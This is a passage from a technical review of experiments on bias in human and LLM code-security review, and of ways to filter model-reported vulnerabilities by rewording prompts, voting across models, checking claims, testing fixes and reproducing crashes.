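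### Comments that point to another bug

A comment from an earlier reviewer could remind people to look for similar bugs or distract them from different ones. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested both possibilities with 85 developers, using two Java changes that each contained two bugs of one type and one of another. Half the participants saw a comment identifying one of the paired bugs. The study measured how many participants found the other bug in the pair and how many found the unrelated bug.

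| Subject of the comment | Found the similar bug, with comment | Found the similar bug, no comment | Found the different bug, with comment | Found the different bug, no comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing check for an empty (null) parameter | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Unhandled corner case | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment about the null parameter raised detection of the similar bug from 12% to 62%. Reviewers often assume that the calling code has already checked parameters, so few looked for this bug without the comment. The comment about a corner case had no significant effect, probably because people already look for such cases.

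Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of neglected bugs without making them more likely to miss others. Their evidence supports the reminder effect well, but it is much less certain that comments don't cause reviewers to miss other bugs. Across the two changes, 63% of people who saw a comment found the different bug, compared with 71% of those who didn't. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of nearly 30 percentage points to a gain of about 11.

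Still, this design is better suited to detecting blind spots than most tests that give a model the name of a CWE class, because participants were supposed to find every bug. The bugs were functional rather than security flaws, and every comment was true. The paper doesn't report false alarms, so it can't show whether reading about a missing check led people to report missing checks where there were none.

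### File order and the author's identity

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and people tend to start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) found that later files received fewer comments in 138 open-source Java projects, even after accounting for factors such as the number of changed lines. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that comment counts measure activity, not whether reviewers find the important problems.

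Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment with 106 people. They put a corner-case bug and a missing `break` statement in the first and last of five files, and randomized which came first. When the corner-case bug was in the first file, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last. For the missing `break`, the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be chance. The first file was visible on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes, and the last for 6.1.

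People's own accounts are a poor guide to what influenced a review. About three-quarters of the participants said that a bug's position hadn't affected whether they found it. In Spadini and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, half of the people who saw the corner-case comment and found the similar bug said they were extremely influenced by the comment, although its measured effect was not significant.

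Information about the author can affect human judgments too, as it did in Butler and colleagues' experiment with Microsoft engineers. Spadini and colleagues describe an observational study by Thongtanunam and Hassan, in which reviewers were more likely to approve changes by people they had often worked with. This doesn't prove bias, because familiar colleagues may write better changes.

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's choice of patch depends on whether they think a human or a model wrote it. For each of four real vulnerabilities, 111 students and 14 professionals chose between two patches. The researchers then told them that a human had written one and a language model the other, and let them choose again. In fact, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the patches.

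The researchers randomly attributed each participant's original choice to a human or a model, which helps separate a preference for human work from a general tendency to reconsider. Most participants ignored the label, but some switched to the patch labeled as human-written, and some admitted the bias. Both patches passed the relevant tests, so switching didn't necessarily mean choosing a worse fix.

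In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 participants, people spent longer reviewing code labeled as LLM-generated but didn't examine it more thoroughly.

### Reviewers who see a tool's findings first

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In code review, it could lead someone to accept a false finding or stop looking for problems after reaching the end of the tool's list. In an experiment with 29 professional developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compared reviewing code alone with starting from a ChatGPT review or an idealized review that listed all the important issues. According to *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), the developers given an AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere.

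This seems to conflict with Spadini and colleagues' finding that an existing comment did no clear harm. A full review may look more complete than a single comment, giving people more reason to stop searching. But both experiments were small, and neither focused on security flaws.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) measured how often 86 participants rejected correct machine-written assertions and accepted incorrect ones. An assertion states what should be true at some point in a program. Participants rejected about 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. They were about equally confident when judging either kind.

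Explanations in plain language didn't help overall. Poor ones reduced the odds of a correct judgment by 42% while making people more confident. A vulnerability report also combines a claim with an explanation, so a fluent but wrong report could have a similar effect. However, judging an assertion is a different task from judging a vulnerability report, so the size of the effect might not carry over.

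The tool's reputation may also matter. Iannone and colleagues cite an experiment by Papotti and colleagues in which people were more willing to accept a patch from a specialized security tool than from a general repair tool. That preference is reasonable if the security tool produces better patches, but a problem if people are also more willing to accept its wrong ones.

Mentioning security to developers may not be enough to make them consider it when they work with an assistant. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote security-related code with and without GitHub Copilot. They knew that the researchers would evaluate security, but only a few explicitly considered it when using Copilot. None produced a fully secure solution with or without Copilot, so the assistant wasn't the only cause of the insecure code.

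### Where people and models differ

Experiments on human reviewers use many people and very little code. *Less is More*, for example, had 150 reviewers but only two flaws, both in one code change. The results show how much people differ on a particular flaw, but not whether the same instruction would help with a different one, such as a buffer overflow. Experiments on models cover many more flaws but test only a few models.

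Tiredness and interruptions can affect people in ways that have no direct equivalent in a model. In *Less is More*, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, and people who had longer interruptions were less likely to find it. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that people miss bugs in later files because of declining attention or limited working memory. A model starts each new conversation without fatigue, although an agent can run out of budget before it reaches the flaw.

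People can also be held responsible for what they miss. The participants in these online experiments were mostly anonymous volunteers, often rewarded only with a $5 donation to charity, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But shared responsibility can make a reviewer less careful too. One person who missed the MD5 flaw wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Danilova and colleagues' freelancers said they felt responsible for security, yet they didn't focus on it in their reviews.

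Testing the same reviewer under two framings is much harder with people than with models. A researcher can show a model the same function under two prompts in separate conversations, and the second answer won't depend on the first. A person remembers the code and may want to appear consistent. Most of these experiments therefore compared different people, so they couldn't measure how often a reviewer's verdict changed with the framing, or how often it would have changed without any change in framing. Getting another independent human verdict also takes another reviewer and another full review, while a model can be queried again, though someone still has to check any new findings.

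## Filtering findings by repeating the question in different words

If wording can change a verdict, an auditor can check each finding by asking about it again in different words. Suppose a model reports that `set_label` can write past the end of `label`. The auditor could ask about that finding in three separate conversations: once neutrally, once saying that the code passed a review, and once saying that someone suspects a flaw. Alternatively, the auditor could keep the prompt fixed and show the model equivalent versions of the function, for example with new variable names. Either way, the auditor drops any finding that the model rejects at least once.

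Repeating a whole audit and keeping only the overlap is a much stricter filter, because an agent can miss a flaw by never opening the file. Galea Curmi and Wilde scanned the same codebase twice with each model. Of the confirmed flaws a model found in either run, between 35% and 83% appeared in both, depending on the model, so keeping only the overlap would have discarded 17% to 65% of them. Requiring two models to agree would also have discarded the 14.3% of the 265 confirmed flaws that were each found by only one model.

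### Agreement on a verdict, a location and a cause

Answers can agree that code is vulnerable without agreeing on why. Here are three possible answers about `set_label`.

| Prompt | Verdict | Line | Stated cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Vulnerable | 2 | `len` can exceed the size of `label` |
| Code passed a review | Vulnerable | 2 | `src` might be null |
| Someone suspects a flaw | Vulnerable | 3 | The final zero can land past the end of `label` |

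All three answers agree on the verdict. The neutral and "passed a review" answers agree on the location but describe different problems. The neutral and "suspects a flaw" answers point to different lines but the same cause, because one check on `len` would fix both. Two reports can be treated as agreeing on cause if the same fix would resolve both.

Agreement on the verdict alone is weak evidence of a real flaw. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' experiment, roughly half or more of the correct detections under the neutral prompt came with a wrong explanation, so three "vulnerable" answers could easily describe three flaws that don't exist. A yes-or-no question also has only one wrong answer, so two mistaken verdicts on the same code always match. Wrong explanations can differ, so they are less likely to match by chance.

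Matching causes takes more work, because models describe the same flaw in different words. Galea Curmi and Wilde searched automatically for reports that might share a cause, then used a model to help decide which ones did. Matching errors can make agreement look higher or lower than it is.

### When agreement adds information

Suppose the three framings change only the suspicion score above which a model flags a function, from 0.3 under the bug-leaning prompt to 0.5 under the neutral one and 0.7 under the safe-leaning one. The functions flagged under all three prompts are then the ones that score above 0.7, and the auditor could have found the same functions with the safe-leaning prompt alone.

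Now suppose instead that the prompts make independent errors, each with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.3. The chance that all three flag a function is then

0.8³ ≈ 0.51 for a vulnerable function

0.3³ = 0.027 for a safe one.

The filter loses more than a third of the detections but removes 91% of the false alarms. Keeping findings that at least two of the three prompts flag would improve recall to 0.90 and the false positive rate to 0.22.

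A simple model covers the cases in between. With probability ρ, a single judgment determines all three verdicts, and otherwise the verdicts are independent. The correlation between any two verdicts is then ρ, and the chance that all three prompts flag a function is

ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*p*³,

where *p* is the chance that one prompt flags it. The table applies this to a program with 10,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable.

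| Correlation | Recall | False positive rate | True reports | False reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 5 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 7 | 1,633 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 7 | 2,452 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 8 | 2,997 |

Even with independent errors, most of the surviving reports are false because vulnerable functions are so rare.

The correlation can also differ between vulnerable and safe code. If the model detects the same real flaws under every wording but its false alarms vary, the filter could keep a recall of 0.80 and cut the false positive rate to 0.027. If instead the correct detections vary and the false alarms stay the same, recall would fall to 0.51 and the filter would remove no false alarms. The filter is useful to the extent that false alarms are less stable than correct detections, which an auditor can check only on code with known labels.

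For two prompts that each flag a share *p* of the safe functions, the correlation is

ρ = (share flagged by both − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

If two prompts each flag 30 of 100 safe functions, and 20 of those functions are the same, the correlation ρ between their false positives is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.52. If their false positives were independent, the prompts would have about 9 in common.

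This calculation has to cover many functions. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) estimated the correlation between repeated answers separately for each mathematics problem and found it negative every time. But for a single problem with *N* answers, the formula gives −1/(*N* − 1) however many are correct, so the result is not evidence that the errors were independent.

A filter that keeps only the findings reported under every prompt can't keep more than its strictest prompt does, however correlated the answers are. For GPT-4o-mini, a filter that included Alexopoulos and colleagues' strong-assurance prompt would discard at least 96% of the vulnerable files, regardless of the other prompts.

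### How correlated the errors are

Shahriar and colleagues' results are closest to the single-threshold case, although some of Claude's verdicts moved in opposite directions, possibly because of run-to-run variation. Liu and Gao found that prompt changes favoring neither answer produced flip rates similar to those from changes to the notes. A finding might therefore disappear after any change because the verdict was close to the threshold. A fair test of the filter would compare three different wordings with three repeats of the neutral prompt. If the repeats remove as many false alarms and keep as many real flaws, rewording the prompt has no added benefit.

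Research outside security suggests that varying the prompt may not make errors much more independent. Nitarach had a model attempt 50 competition problems eight times each and took the most common answer, with some weighting for confidence. With the standard prompt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs (range 34 to 42). With three mixtures of different reasoning prompts, it solved 40, 40 and 38. Because each mixture was run only once, these results show only that mixing prompts had no large benefit, although Nitarach concludes that it makes results worse.

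Adding more votes doesn't solve the problem either. Nitarach gives the effective number of independent votes as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

If the votes' errors have a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and a thousand to only 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains that this is because correlated errors keep the variance of the share of correct votes from shrinking to zero as the number of voters grows.

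Using different models helps more than rewording the question, though different models also share mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the prompts. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for their diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The differences were mostly small, such as 9.0 versus 9.9 wrong answers per 100 on one general-knowledge test.

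Shared mistakes can be very common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance because the questions had few options, so the figure could be much lower for free-form explanations of a flaw.

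There is less evidence from security. In *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner* (2025), voting across models corrected some of the best model's mistakes, mainly on integer overflows and flaws that devalue a token. The cases that both the vote and the best model got wrong were mainly access control flaws.

### Combining verdicts over edited code

Hort and colleagues tested whether combining verdicts on equivalent versions of code improves them. They used two small trained detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, on 2,732 C functions. They discarded published edits that changed the code's behavior, and the remaining 16 edits produced an average of 6.3 edited versions per function.

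The detectors changed their prediction on 49% of the edited versions, about equally in both directions. Hort and colleagues then combined the predictions by majority vote, by averaging the predicted probabilities, and by weighting each edit according to how useful it had been on separate data.

| Method | VulBERTa, accuracy | PLBART, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original code only | 64.7% | 61.8% |
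| Majority vote, ties count as safe | 51.4% | 48.1% |
| Average probability | 52.5% | 50.8% |
| Best weighting | 52.3% | 59.2% |

Every combination did worse than the detector's single prediction on the original code. About 54% of the functions in the dataset are safe, so labeling every function safe would have done better than all of these combinations except the best weighting for PLBART. Averaging the two detectors' predictions on the original code gave 62.5%, still below VulBERTa alone.

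These detectors clearly failed, but the 49% rate is suspicious because it is roughly what would be expected if predictions on the edited code were unrelated to those on the original. Some of the edits came from Risse and Böhme's published code, and in their experiment on the same dataset, edits lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points on average. A difference in how the edited code was formatted for the detectors could explain the discrepancy. The study also didn't test large models that answer a prompt, or the strict rule of keeping only findings that survive every edit.

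Combining different views of code can improve detection when the detectors are trained on those views. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) trained separate small detectors on source text, syntax trees and graphs of the order in which statements run. The best single detector had an F1 of 73%, and combining detectors through voting and logical rules raised F1 to 78%, improving both precision and recall. The researchers appear to have designed the rules after comparing the detectors' results on the test set, so the gain may be smaller on new code.

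### Checking claims and removing context

Liu and Gao instead tried eight ways of presenting an analyzer's notes to stop models from accepting false assurances. The most promising one reworded each assurance as something to verify. It raised deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions under false assurances from 64% to 82%. The model caught 16 functions it had previously missed and missed one it had previously caught.

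In a repeat test on new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance. The first result probably overstated the benefit, because the same 83 functions were used both to pick the best of four methods and to measure it. Anyone who tries several prompts and reports the best one risks the same mistake.

Other changes to the prompt helped little. Printing the contradicting source line right next to a false assurance didn't help. Removing all the assurances didn't help when they were false, and it lowered recall by 10 points when they were true.

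Checking the claims in a separate call worked better. The model received the function and the list of claims, quoted the line that settled each claim, and marked it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The audit prompt then listed the confirmed and refuted claims separately. On 300 new pairs, this significantly raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances, from 54% to 66%. For qwen-plus, the increase from 78% to 84% was not significant, and detection with true notes fell by 5 points, which could also be chance.

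Labeling refuted claims as contradicted seems to work better than removing them from the prompt. In earlier development tests, labeling them raised detection by 13 points, while removing them raised it by 6. Another method had the model audit the function before seeing any notes and then reconsider. This helped the model benefit from true notes, but gave only a 5-point gain against false assurances.

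An auditor could use the same method on a model's own findings by splitting each report into claims that can be checked against the code. For `set_label`, the claims would be that the caller controls `len`, that `label` holds 32 bytes, and that no check comes before the copy. Liu and Gao didn't test this, and deepseek-chat's tendency to refute true alarms suggests that such a filter could remove many real flaws.

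Removing the context before the review is simpler. Alexopoulos and colleagues resubmitted the 32 harmful changes that automated reviewers had approved, and removing the written description restored detection in 16 cases. Removing the commit message and code comments as well restored it in 12 of the other 16. The reviewers had also approved the remaining four with only a plain description, so misleading text wasn't the reason those changes passed.

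Removing only the description restored detection in 12 of 17 cases for Claude Code but in 4 of 15 for CodeRabbit, so a team that does nothing else may leave much of the problem in place. Since some comments state requirements that a reviewer needs, a reasonable compromise would be to review the code alone first, then review it again with the comments and examine any finding that disappears. Both reviews can omit the author's name and reputation.

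### Testing the proposed fix

A model that reports a flaw can usually propose a fix, which the auditor can test. Jin and Chen used this idea to reduce rejections of correct programs. When a model rejected a program and offered a repair, their filter ran the original and the repaired program on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o.

| Original program | Repaired program | Final verdict |
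| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept |
| Passes | Fails | Accept |
| Fails | Passes | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the model again, up to twice; if still unresolved, reject |

With the filter, the share of correct programs rejected, averaged over five models, fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The share of buggy programs accepted rose by at most 2.5 points. The filter only turns rejections into acceptances, so it can't lower this second share. But for Gemini the share fell slightly on two of the three sets, so some of the changes may be run-to-run variation.

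The filter depends on good tests. A team with tests that reliably separate correct programs from buggy ones could often just run those tests and skip the model's verdict. Security flaws are harder to filter this way because ordinary tests rarely include an attack. If every test calls `set_label` with a short string, the vulnerable and repaired versions will behave identically, and the filter will discard a correct finding. To keep that finding, the filter would need at least one test with an oversized input.

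If there are no tests to run, an auditor can ask the model the same question about the code before and after the proposed fix, in separate conversations that don't say which version is which. The auditor keeps the finding if the model flags the original and clears the fixed version. A general tendency to flag code affects both answers, so a model that flags everything will also flag the fixed version and won't confirm the finding.

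Even with Grok 4.3, the best model in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, this filter would have lost about three-quarters of the real flaws, because the model judged both versions correctly in only 25.4% of patched pairs. The filter could also confirm false findings, since a model may clear the "fixed" version because it contains an extra check, even if the original already had an equivalent one. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

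### Crashes and failing tests

A working demonstration depends much less on wording. If a test program passes 500 bytes to the original `set_label` under a tool that detects invalid memory writes, the tool reports an overflow, but it reports nothing for the patched version. The prompt can affect whether a model proposes this test, but not the result once the test is written.

Agreement between prompts has no such outside check, because every answer comes from the same model and can repeat the same misreading. Galea Curmi and Wilde therefore use a model's second look at its own findings only as a filter. They follow it with a source review and require a working demonstration before reporting a flaw to a project's maintainers. The same process led to published CVEs in two other projects, the Axios and python-multipart libraries.

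A crash can still be misleading if the test calls `set_label` directly, because the function's callers may already limit `len`. The test should therefore start from input that an attacker controls. Failing to produce a crash is only weak evidence that the code is safe.

Some flaws don't produce a crash. A program can hash passwords with MD5 or write them to a log and still run normally. A test can show that one user can delete another's data, but someone has to decide that this isn't allowed. Flaws that depend on rare timing, special hardware or an unusual configuration may be real but very hard to reproduce. A person has to judge flaws like these by comparing the code with a written requirement, and dropping every finding without a demonstration would remove them.

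### A minimal protocol for reporting an audit

A reader can't judge a list of findings without knowing how readily the model flags code and how much its answers vary. The following information, shown with invented numbers, would be enough for a basic assessment.

| What to report | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts | Full text of all four prompts tried, including the two not used, and any author or change information shown |
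| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature, harness and budget |
| Repeats | Three identical runs; 61 findings in total, 34 of them in every run, matched by cause |
| Flip rate | On 300 functions, 9% of verdicts changed between identical runs and 13% between wordings |
| Known-safe code | The same prompts flagged 12 of 300 safe functions |
| Missing verdicts | No readable answer for 7 functions |
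| Confirmation | Of the 61 findings: 8 reproduced, 21 confirmed by reading, 20 rejected, 12 unresolved |

In this example, different wordings account for only about 4 percentage points of the 13% flip rate. The 27 findings that didn't appear in every run should stay in the report with a lower priority, because they may include real flaws that the agent reached only once.

The known-safe code should resemble the code under audit, and someone should read any alerts on patched functions before counting them as false. The sample also has to be fairly large, because a model that flags none of 30 safe functions could still have a false positive rate of about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 functions without a false alarm.

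Error counts should include unresolved findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde count a finding against the model if reviewers couldn't settle it or if something prevented a demonstration. In the example, 20 of the 61 findings were wrong, but 32 (52%) were wrong or unresolved. Reporting both numbers prevents a team from making an audit look more accurate by leaving out the difficult cases.
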